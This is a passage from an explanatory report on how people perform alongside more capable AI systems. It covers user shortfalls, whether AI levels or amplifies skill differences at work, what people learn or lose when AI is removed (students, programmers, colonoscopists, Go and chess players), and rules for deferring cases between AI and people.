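| Conceptual physics | 42 points | 13 points | 31% |
| College maths | 45 points | 21 points | 47% |

The shortfall was larger in subjects where GPT-4o had a larger lead over its users, and in three of the four subjects it was about a third of that lead. The share was higher in college maths, but that figure comes from only 38 questions, so the difference may not be real.

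If users always lose a third of the gap, a better model can't increase the shortfall much on elementary maths, where GPT-4o was already almost perfect. On college maths, people get 28% right alone, so a perfect model would be 72 points ahead of them. Its users would score 76%, compared with 52% for GPT-4o's users, but they would fall 24 points short of the model instead of 21. On this assumption, the shortfall keeps growing only on tasks that AI hasn't yet mastered.

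The share may change, however. Newer products can read files and screenshots, which makes it easier for people to give the model everything it needs. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, most of GPT-4o's failures in conversation happened before the user had a correct answer to accept or reject, so better input could recover much of the lost performance. In the medical trial, it might recover about half.

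Better input would help people less if they can't tell when an answer is good. In Merali's 2025 experiment, the loss rose from zero with the weakest models to more than a point out of 7 with the strongest. A still better model would probably only increase the loss if those people had received excellent answers and failed to recognise them. But if the way they asked had kept them from getting such answers, newer products might already have solved most of the problem.

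*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) criticises AI evaluation for focusing on how well systems perform without people. This is hard to change, partly because new models appear faster than researchers can run experiments with people. Simulated users would be quicker, but they tend to be too good at the task. When Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user, it made too few human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training it on real conversations raised the correlation between its results and people's from about 0.4 to about 0.64, which still leaves much of the variation between questions unexplained.

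A repeat with real people need not be expensive. Chang and colleagues paid each participant $5 plus a bonus of up to $1.30, so 650 people would cost at most about $4,100 before recruitment fees. Letting a random half paste in the question would also show how much of the loss comes from participants leaving out information the model needs.

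## How the user's own skill changes the gain

The capability gap can widen because the model gets better or because a less skilled person uses it. When an employer buys one AI system for a whole department, where some people are much better at the job than others, the gap is wider for the less skilled employees.

### Two predictions

AI might help the weakest users most, because they are furthest behind it. In the averaging model, the gain is (1 − w) times the gap, so if everyone follows the AI equally often, weaker users gain more and differences between users shrink (levelling). AI might instead help the strongest users most, because they know what to ask for and can tell a good answer from a bad one. Differences between users would then grow (amplification).

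Which of these happens can depend on how good the AI is. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions. The weak user is guessing and gets 50% right alone, while the strong user gets 75%, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. The table shows their scores if they toss a coin whenever they disagree with the AI. The last column shows a strong user who settles 90% of disagreements correctly:

| AI alone | Weak user, tossing a coin | Strong user, tossing a coin | Strong user with good judgement |
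|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% (+5) | 67.5% (−7.5) | 85.5% (+10.5) |
| 90% | 70% (+20) | 82.5% (+7.5) | 94.5% (+19.5) |

With the weaker AI, the strong user gains more than the weak one if they have good judgement, and loses out if they don't. With the stronger AI, the strong user can't gain more than the weak one even with excellent judgement, because someone who already gets 75% right can improve by at most 25 points. Amplification should therefore be easier to find where the AI is often wrong, or where the result has no upper limit, as with profit.

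### Customer support

The largest of these studies, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), found that AI assistance narrowed the performance gap between less skilled and more skilled workers. It used data from 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a US software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. The assistant's developer had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

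The company gave agents access at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had just received the assistant with those still waiting for it. Access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Similarly, agents in their first month solved about 0.7 more problems per hour, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing.

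The best agents also solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the assistant's suggestions distracted these agents, or that the agents accepted adequate replies instead of writing better ones. They followed the suggestions about as often as less skilled agents did, which is what the averaging model assumes. The assistant had learned largely from agents like them, so the capability gap between them and the assistant was probably close to zero.

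*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found that the AI had a drawback for the best agents because it disrupted their usual way of working.

### Writing at work

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals, such as marketers and managers, two short writing tasks from their own line of work (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). A random half could use ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for the second task. Average time fell by 40% and average quality rose by 18%, as graded by experienced professionals who didn't know who had used ChatGPT.

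The table estimates second-task grades for people with different first-task grades, using the averages and slopes that Noy and Zhang report. Grades ran from 1 to 7:

| Grade on first task | Second task without ChatGPT | Second task with ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | less than 0.1 |

The weakest writers gained the most in quality and the best gained almost nothing, but good and bad writers alike saved about 10 minutes.

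Most people barely changed what ChatGPT wrote. A third said they had submitted its first answer unedited, and most of those who edited were active for two minutes or less after pasting in the text. Their grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output, so synergy was at best about zero. In the averaging model, w was close to zero too.

In the group with access to ChatGPT, the remaining link between first and second grades may come largely from the fifth who didn't use it. Their first-task grades were no different from the others'. If they wrote as the control group did, they account for more than half of the remaining link.

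### Consultants inside and outside the frontier

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who ran the recruiter experiment described earlier, also led a study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier" to mean the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that it doesn't. The frontier is "jagged" because two tasks that look equally hard can fall on opposite sides.

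Consultants using GPT-4 worked about 25% faster than the control group on 18 tasks within the AI's capabilities, such as developing a new product idea, and graders scored their work more than 40% higher. According to the abstract of the 2023 version, *Navigating the jagged technological frontier*, below-average consultants improved on their own scores by 43% and above-average consultants by 17%. The same gain in points is a larger percentage of a lower starting score, but the two groups' gains would be equal in points only if the above-average consultants had started with scores about 2.5 times as high.

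The researchers had also designed a business case that GPT-4 would get wrong, because solving it meant combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. Using GPT-4 made consultants less likely to solve this case. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the study, 84.5% of consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in two groups with GPT-4, one of which had also received an introduction to writing prompts.

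The AI was also much weaker than the consultants on this case, so the capability gap was strongly negative. If GPT-4's answer was always wrong, it misled between 16% and 29% of the consultants who would otherwise have been right, so most of them kept to the correct answer. But MIT Sloan reports that even highly skilled workers didn't find it obvious where the frontier of the AI's abilities lay.

### Entrepreneurs in Kenya

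*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in which AI advice widened the gap between high and low performers. The researchers recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from fast-food stalls to poultry farms. A random half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for business advice over WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide, which almost nobody seems to have used. The researchers classed the owners as high or low performers by their revenue and profits before the experiment.

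The assistant had no detectable effect on average. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made low performers do nearly 10% worse and may have made high performers do over 15% better. In the 2024 version, the loss for low performers was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the gain for high performers could have been (p = 0.07). The difference between the groups is better established than the high performers' gain.

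High and low performers asked about similar topics and received similar advice. A program trained to tell the two groups apart by their questions did no better than chance. The average user received about 24 suggestions, and the groups differed in what they did next. High performers described changes specific to their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in a cyber café. Low performers were more likely to cut prices or advertise, which loses money if sales don't rise enough.

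This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. About 39% of low performers who didn't have the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised that share by 12 percentage points. If those extra owners accounted for the whole loss, each would have had to lose roughly 70% to 85% of their revenue and profits. Some owners who would have cut prices anyway may have cut them further because of the advice, and the researchers' word counts wouldn't show this.

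High performance may also reflect a business's location or its owner's savings rather than the owner's skill. An owner with savings can act on advice that a poorer one can't afford to follow. Otis and colleagues say they don't know whether better choices by the low performers would have removed the harm.

### Experienced programmers

The slowdown that METR found in early 2025 is often the first figure people mention about AI and skilled workers. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each. METR (2026) has since published results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools:

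| Experiment | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates point to a speedup, though neither is clearly different from zero. They probably understate it. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, probably the ones where AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

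METR thinks AI was probably speeding up programmers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis posted on a forum, estimates a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions its author deliberately chose to favor large time savings. The 19% slowdown, measured with the tools of early 2025, therefore shouldn't be read as a current figure.

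The slowdown also doesn't count against levelling, because all of the original programmers were experienced and the trial can't show how novices would have done. The averaging model predicts a slowdown when the person is stronger than the AI, which fits experts working on code they know well. The result does challenge the view that skilled people always know how to get value from AI. These programmers could have saved time by not using it, but as an earlier section described, they believed it was making them faster.

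### Copying, choosing and spotting mistakes

The studies differ in many ways, and three of the differences might explain why some found levelling and one found amplification.

In some jobs, people can use the AI's output without changing it. If someone submits a press release that ChatGPT wrote, their own writing skill doesn't affect the grade. This explains Noy and Zhang's results almost completely. It also fits customer support, where productivity rose by about 10% among the agents who followed the fewest suggestions at first and by nearly 25% among those who followed the most (though these agents may have differed in other ways). In Kenya, owners had to adapt the assistant's advice before they could use it. For example, an owner had to turn "improve customer service" into something that worked at a particular food stall.

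But copying brings everyone closer to the AI's level, so it helps weak users only if that level is higher than their own. Copying GPT-4's answer to the misleading case made the consultants perform worse.

Having to choose among suggestions could also favour stronger users, and Otis and colleagues prefer this explanation. They argue that in earlier studies the AI's output was either nearly all useful or nearly all harmful, whereas their entrepreneurs had to pick a few good ideas from a mixed list. The mixture matters, because customer support agents also chose which suggestions to follow, taking only 38% on average, yet the weakest agents still gained most. Their assistant had learned from the best agents and offered nothing when it had too little data on a topic, so a poor choice probably did little harm.

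If the assistant's good and bad suggestions had cancelled out, an owner who picked among them at random would have broken even on average. The low performers lost nearly 10%, so either they chose worse than at random or the typical suggestion was bad for businesses like theirs. In the second case, ignoring the assistant would have been their best choice.

Finally, a novice may not notice mistakes that an expert would catch. The mammography experiment in the section on advice tests this fairly directly. Experience mattered little when the AI's suggestion was right but much more when it was wrong. At the reported rates, the experienced group would be only about 3 points ahead with an AI that is right 95% of the time, and about 14 points ahead with one that is right half the time. The same AI tool could therefore even out differences between users on easy cases but preserve them on hard ones.

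This fits the other studies reasonably well. Noy and Zhang's tasks didn't require precise facts, so there were few mistakes to catch. A support agent who sends a bad reply may hear from the customer within minutes, while a shopkeeper who cuts prices may wait weeks to learn whether it worked, and even then can't be sure why sales changed. The consultants are a partial exception, because the misleading case also fooled some highly skilled people, and skill gives no advantage when experts can't see the error either.

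The explanation based on copying has the most support, because researchers observed people copying and could compare their work with the AI's own. The evidence on choosing comes mainly from one experiment, in which the researchers looked for an explanation after finding the result. No study here varied these features while keeping the people and the AI the same. A new experiment could fairly easily do this by giving some entrepreneurs 24 suggestions and others a single one that a local business adviser had checked. If choosing was the problem, low performers should stop losing money when they get the checked suggestion.

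Skill at the job may also matter less than skill at using AI. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) calls the latter "AI interaction competence", the ability to state a goal, interpret the answer and improve on it over several attempts. In its education experiment, training and a structured way of working reduced the differences between users without lowering average performance. This agrees with Riedl and Weidmann's finding that some people work better with AI regardless of how well they work alone. But it doesn't explain the results in Kenya, where high and low performers asked much the same questions.

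### When the spread in results is misleading

AI can shrink the differences in people's work without making their abilities more alike. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, by the estimates in the table, two writers who would have scored 3.1 and 4.8 without ChatGPT score 4.3 and 4.8 with it. They are no closer in ability, because the weaker one has submitted text that ChatGPT wrote. To test whether people also improve from using an AI, researchers have to take it away, which the next section covers.

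When workers use AI, a manager who sees only the finished work may no longer be able to tell who is good at the job. The grade on the first task accounted for about 17% of the variation in grades on the second without ChatGPT, and about 2% with it. Differences in skill would still matter on a task that the AI gets wrong, and the manager would have less idea whom to give it to.

Levelling can also appear in the data without the AI causing it. As the first section noted, luck affects any test score, so very low and very high scores both tend to move back toward the average next time. This regression to the mean was large in Noy and Zhang's experiment. Without help, people who scored 2 on the first task averaged about 3.1 on the second, and those who scored 6 averaged about 4.8. If a study had given everyone ChatGPT and compared their grades before and after, the weakest writers would have appeared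 to gain 2.3 points from it, twice the real effect, and the best would have appeared to lose 1.2 points because of it.

Noy and Zhang avoided this error by comparing people who had the same first grade, with and without ChatGPT. The Kenyan experiment also had a control group at each level of performance. The 43% and 17% gains among consultants are less certain because they are measured against each person's own earlier score, so regression to the mean may explain some of the difference between the two gains.

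Brynjolfsson and colleagues averaged each agent's results over three months to reduce the role of luck. The best agents didn't slow down after getting the assistant, so regression to the mean can't be the whole explanation, although a real gain could have hidden a small decline. The results by experience are stronger evidence, because luck doesn't affect how many months someone has worked. New agents would have improved anyway as they learned the job, but the researchers adjusted for that.

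A test with a maximum score can produce false levelling too, because people who already score highly can gain only a few more points. Points also get harder to earn as scores approach the maximum, as in the item response example from the previous section.

The grading scale probably didn't cause the levelling in Noy and Zhang's experiment, because even the best writers averaged about 4.8 out of 7 on the second task and had room to improve. But they mostly submitted ChatGPT's text, so they couldn't do much better than ChatGPT. The best support agents were measured by problems solved per hour, which has no fixed maximum, so a scoring limit can't easily explain why they gained nothing.

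The choice of measure may still affect which pattern researchers find. The Kenya experiment was the only one of these to measure profit, which has no upper limit, so it could record even a doubling of a shopkeeper's income. Writing scores were capped at 7, which left good writers less room to show improvement.

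## What people learn and unlearn beside a more capable AI

To find out what people learn from working with an AI, researchers take it away and compare them with people who never had it.

### Performance with the AI and without it

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone can do now, with whatever help they have, from learning, which is a lasting change in what they can do. Suppose a student scores 60% alone and 90% with an AI. A month later she still scores 90% with it, but her score alone could have fallen to 50% or risen to 75%, and the joint score can't show which. Even an improvement to 65% would be a poor result if classmates who practised without AI had reached 75%.

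Most data on AI at work can't show what people learn or unlearn by using it, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out. Usage records cover huge numbers of people, but only while they are using the AI. Experiments that test people afterwards are much smaller.

In some of those experiments, people learned nothing that lasted. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI helped non-technical consultants with data science. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton, because the consultants lost their new abilities as soon as they lost access to it. In other experiments, people who had used an AI did worse afterwards than those who hadn't.

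### Better practice, no better exam

The best-known of these is a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran with GPT-4. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* adds that it took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, in about fifty classrooms and over four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised maths with a plain assistant that worked like ChatGPT. Others had a tutoring version, which gave hints but not the answer, and a control group had no AI. All of them then took an exam without AI:

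| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice problems | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | +48% | −17% |
| Tutoring version | +127% | about the same |

These are relative changes. For example, if students without AI had scored 40% in both practice and the exam, those with the plain assistant would have scored 59% in practice and 33% in the exam, and those with the tutoring version would have scored 91% and 40%.

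Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm to students using the plain assistant as a "crutch" during practice. A student who copies half the answers practices on only half the problems. If copying teaches nothing, the assistant would have to make each remaining problem twice as instructive for that student to learn as much as they would without it.

The tutoring version, which people often cite as a success, prevented most of the harm. But KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised on their own, even though they had solved more than twice as many practice problems. A school that judged the tool by practice scores would have expected much better exam results.

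According to Knowledge at Wharton, the students who used AI, including the high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned.

### Copying code and asking questions

Adults learning something for their job might be more careful than students. Shen and Tamkin tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

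The group with AI scored about 50% on the quiz, and the group without it scored about 65%. (The paper calls this a 17% difference, but its reported gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points.) The estimate is imprecise because each group had 26 people. Its size and spread imply a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points.

The AI didn't save a significant amount of time either. Programmers with it averaged about 23 minutes, and those without it about 25. The group without AI learned more despite completing less, since four of its members never finished the second task.

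The groups differed most on questions about finding mistakes in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how Trio fails. People need the same debugging skill to check an AI's code. The reviewer in the section on advice, who caught half of an AI's errors, could improve on an AI that was up to 91% accurate. If the reviewer had learned less and caught only 30%, with everything else the same, that limit would fall to 86%.

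Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and found six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
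| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, while the other 12 averaged 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. Copying code didn't seem to rule out learning, since two people did so and then asked enough questions to get the best scores of all. (Two people are far too few to recommend their method.)

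The study doesn't show that asking the AI for explanations makes people learn, because the programmers chose for themselves how to use it. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The researchers also told everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to stop and ask questions. Fewer new employees might copy the AI's work if their firm gave them time to learn.

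Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm than their chat assistant did, because people using the assistant at least had to think about what to ask. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Giving up sooner

An AI could also affect how hard people try once it is gone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three experiments with 1,222 online participants in total. People worked on fractions or reading comprehension, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. For the fractions, the assistant already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough. Then it disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone or skip:

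| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach 3 by asking the AI. As a result, the experiment kept 97% of the AI group but only 74% of the control group. The second experiment used a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the difference in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. That difference is still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019), but the difference in skipping could be (p = 0.24).

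Skipping can explain at most about half of the shortfall in scores in each experiment, and that assumes people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest of the shortfall came from problems they attempted and got wrong.

The result of the reading experiment probably reflects lower effort more than lost ability. Adults are unlikely to lose reading skills in fifteen minutes, and the control group had practised on only five more questions than the AI group, too few to teach much. Liu and colleagues suggest that after instant answers, ordinary work feels slower than it should. People may also have been annoyed at losing a useful tool. The control groups in the second and third experiments lost a sidebar too, but it had contained only old solutions or general tips. Nobody's pay depended on the answers, so people with more at stake might have kept trying.

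The second experiment also shows why comparisons between ways of using an AI can mislead:

| How people used the AI | Share of the AI group | Solved afterwards | Change from pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 61% | 65% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | +11 points |
| Control group | – | 77% | +1 point |

People who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than the control group, though neither group used it. Ignoring the AI can't have improved their fraction skills, so they must have been more able or more motivated, even though the groups had scored similarly on the three easy pretest problems. The people who asked for direct answers may have been less able or less motivated. But the experiment assigned access to the AI at random, and access lowered scores by 6 points on average. If it didn't lower anyone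 else's scores, it must have lowered the scores of those who asked for answers by about 10 points on average. Most of their 12-point deficit could therefore be a real effect of the AI.

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might have worn off within an hour. They mention a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse later. The evidence over years is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern that the paper links to AI was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had been on teams for two major programming competitions. The paper suggests that qualifying for such competitions selects people who use AI to add to their practice instead of replacing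 it. It is also possible that very strong programmers improve quickly whatever they do.

### Losing a skill that people already had

Students and new Trio users were still learning a skill, but experts could lose one they had mastered. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025). The study concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera passes them.

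The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they performed without AI. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) would mean a missed finding in about one in 17 patients.

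However, the researchers did not randomize doctors or periods. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, and detection may have changed for seasonal or other reasons. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences between patients, but they could only adjust for differences they had measured.

A newer study found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any type) of at least 5 millimetres:

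| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, the AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly better or worse than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of a finding were 0.93 times as high as before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure in Poland was 0.69, which is below that interval, so the Norwegian study is evidence against a loss of that size.

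The two studies may still both be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on some patients during the months when they examined others without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill could disappear once doctors stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI while they had it. If they had been ignoring it, they could not have become dependent on it. The studies also used different measures, and a doctor who starts missing very small adenomas would do worse only on the Polish one.

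The lack of change among the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. The last phase came an average of 17 months after the first, so gains from ordinary experience could have hidden a loss. But an earlier study that Pedersen and colleagues cite found that trainees' detection rates stop rising after about 300 colonoscopies. Some of the inexperienced doctors also performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

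AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI did better later, but the study compared only six doctors.

### Learning from superhuman players

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the history of the board game Go. Strong programs became available to other players in 2017. Professionals could then study with an AI far better than they were, but still had to play without one.

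In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analyzed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 to find out whether the players had improved. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the best move. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

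On average, each move reduced a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points less than before. The analysis covered the first 60 moves of each game, 30 per player, so by that stage a player would be about 18 percentage points more likely to win against an opponent who played as before, by KataGo's estimate.

Several results suggest that the players did more than memorise the AI's moves. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer follow any previously recorded sequence. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the AI's best line, where a memorised sequence would not help.

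They also experimented more successfully. Before 2016, the first novel move in a game was about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was only 0.1 points worse, and it tended to come earlier in the game.

This before-and-after comparison has no control group, but it is hard to think of another reason for such a sudden change. Another limitation is that KataGo scored the moves, and its scores may favour an AI's style of play. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 749,190 moves from around the release of a Go program. It also found better play, especially early in the game, and more agreement with the AI's suggestions, so some of the improvement is probably imitation.

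*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studied over 20,000 chess players and 500,000 tournament games from the time when people first bought chess computers. An earlier version, *Where AI Is A Game Changer*, explains that these computers spread quickly in Western countries after 1977 but reached the Soviet Union widely only after the fall of the Iron Curtain. This delay provides a comparison group. Players with access to a chess computer improved because it could replace human training partners when they were scarce. But the computers didn't make typically human mistakes, so players didn't learn to exploit such mistakes by training with them.

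Those computers were much weaker than the best players of the time, so a machine doesn't have to be superhuman to be useful for training. The Go and chess studies also measure something different from the classroom experiment. Players practised with the machine and then competed without it, so they would have gained little by only copying its moves.

### Teaching a machine's ideas to grandmasters

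Go players had to work out for themselves what the AI was doing. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero, DeepMind's superhuman chess program, for ideas that people didn't yet have, and tried to teach them those ideas.

AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that corresponded to particular plans. They kept the patterns that were characteristic of AlphaZero's games but not of human games, and that another AI could learn from examples. Then they made puzzles from positions in which each plan mattered.

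Four grandmasters first solved puzzles on three or four ideas each. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. The table counts an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
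| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then retreated to that square. On seeing this, the grandmaster called it "clever". The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles on this idea and two in the next four.

Each grandmaster attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, and their combined score rose from about 13 out of 52 to 24. No control group attempted both sets without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so the improvement may have come from an easier second set, or from the grandmasters simply learning to expect surprising answers. The result is an encouraging sign that people can learn from a superhuman program, but it doesn't establish how much they learned.

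### Is any gap too large to learn across?

Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters partly because AlphaZero's ideas might lie within their zone of proximal development. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used this term for tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help from someone more capable. Easier tasks teach the learner little, and harder ones are too difficult even with help.

The definition doesn't limit how far ahead the teacher can be. A mathematics professor can teach fractions to a child if the professor picks suitable problems and explains them at the child's level. On this view, how well a much stronger AI teaches depends on whether the learner can use its help.

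A more capable AI might not be a better teacher by default. An engine's best move may depend on a follow-up that the learner would never find, which is the skill-compatibility problem from the section on games applied to teaching. A very reliable AI also gives people less reason to think about a problem themselves, so a larger capability gap could reduce learning by reducing effort. But a more capable AI may also be better at spotting what a learner has misunderstood.

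None of these experiments shows how the size of the teacher's lead affects learning, because none varied the lead while keeping the help the same. Bastani and colleagues varied the form of the help but used GPT-4 for both assistants. Shen and Tamkin, and Liu and colleagues, each compared one model with no AI. Schut and colleagues taught four players of similar strength using only AlphaZero, after removing ideas that another AI couldn't learn. The remaining ideas were more likely to be teachable, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's play is beyond people. The closest evidence comes from *Where AI Is A Game Changer*, in which players gained from chess computers that were "sufficiently strong". That suggests a training partner needs some minimum strength, but not that there is a maximum.

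The size of the capability gap alone doesn't determine whether people learn. Go professionals improved after studying with programs that no human could beat, while school students learned less with GPT-4, which was much less dominant in its field. Professionals also have years to study and a strong reason to do so, which could matter more than anything about the AI.

Chess engines would make it fairly easy to test directly how the size of the capability gap affects learning. Researchers could randomly assign club players to study the same positions with engines rated 200, 600 or 1,500 points above them, and show only each engine's preferred move. The players would then solve new positions alone, and a much stronger engine would judge their answers. If players who studied with the strongest of the three engines learned less than those who studied with the middle one, a 1,500-point gap would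 be too large for this kind of help. Repeating the test with explanations written for club players would show whether better teaching could make up for the larger gap.

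## Dividing the work and adapting the AI to a less capable user

Someone who is worse than an AI at a whole task may still be better suited to part of it. Suppose a couple asks an AI to plan their new kitchen. The AI knows more than they do about cabinets, wiring and prices, but they know that the floor slopes, and only they can say whether they would rather have a big table or more storage. They may also be better at one step, such as judging whether a colour suits the room, and they have to live with the result if the plan is wrong.

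Accuracy scores capture some of these contributions better than others. Researchers can see a person's strength at one step if they score each step separately. Scores reflect the value of private information only if the test includes some, and most benchmarks give the AI every fact it needs. Preferences usually have no correct answer to score against, so an AI could score 100% on a design exam and still plan a kitchen the client doesn't want. Accuracy scores don't measure responsibility at all. A hospital may want a doctor to answer for each diagnosis even if an AI would make fewer mistakes, though this protects patients only if the doctor can tell when something is wrong.

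Users' preferences matter more when they hand over longer jobs. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that people who delegate to an AI agent also give up much of their control over how it does the work. The agent can then pass its developer's tests and still fail the user, often in ways the user doesn't notice.

### Deferral

In deferral, a rule sends each case either to the AI or to a person, usually according to how confident the AI is. Suppose an AI and a fact-checker can each judge whether 1,000 statements are true. The numbers are invented, and the AI is calibrated:

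| AI's confidence | Statements | AI right | Person right | Who decides | Right with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 700 | 686 | 560 | AI | 686 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 150 | AI | 160 |
| 55% | 100 | 55 | 70 | Person | 70 |
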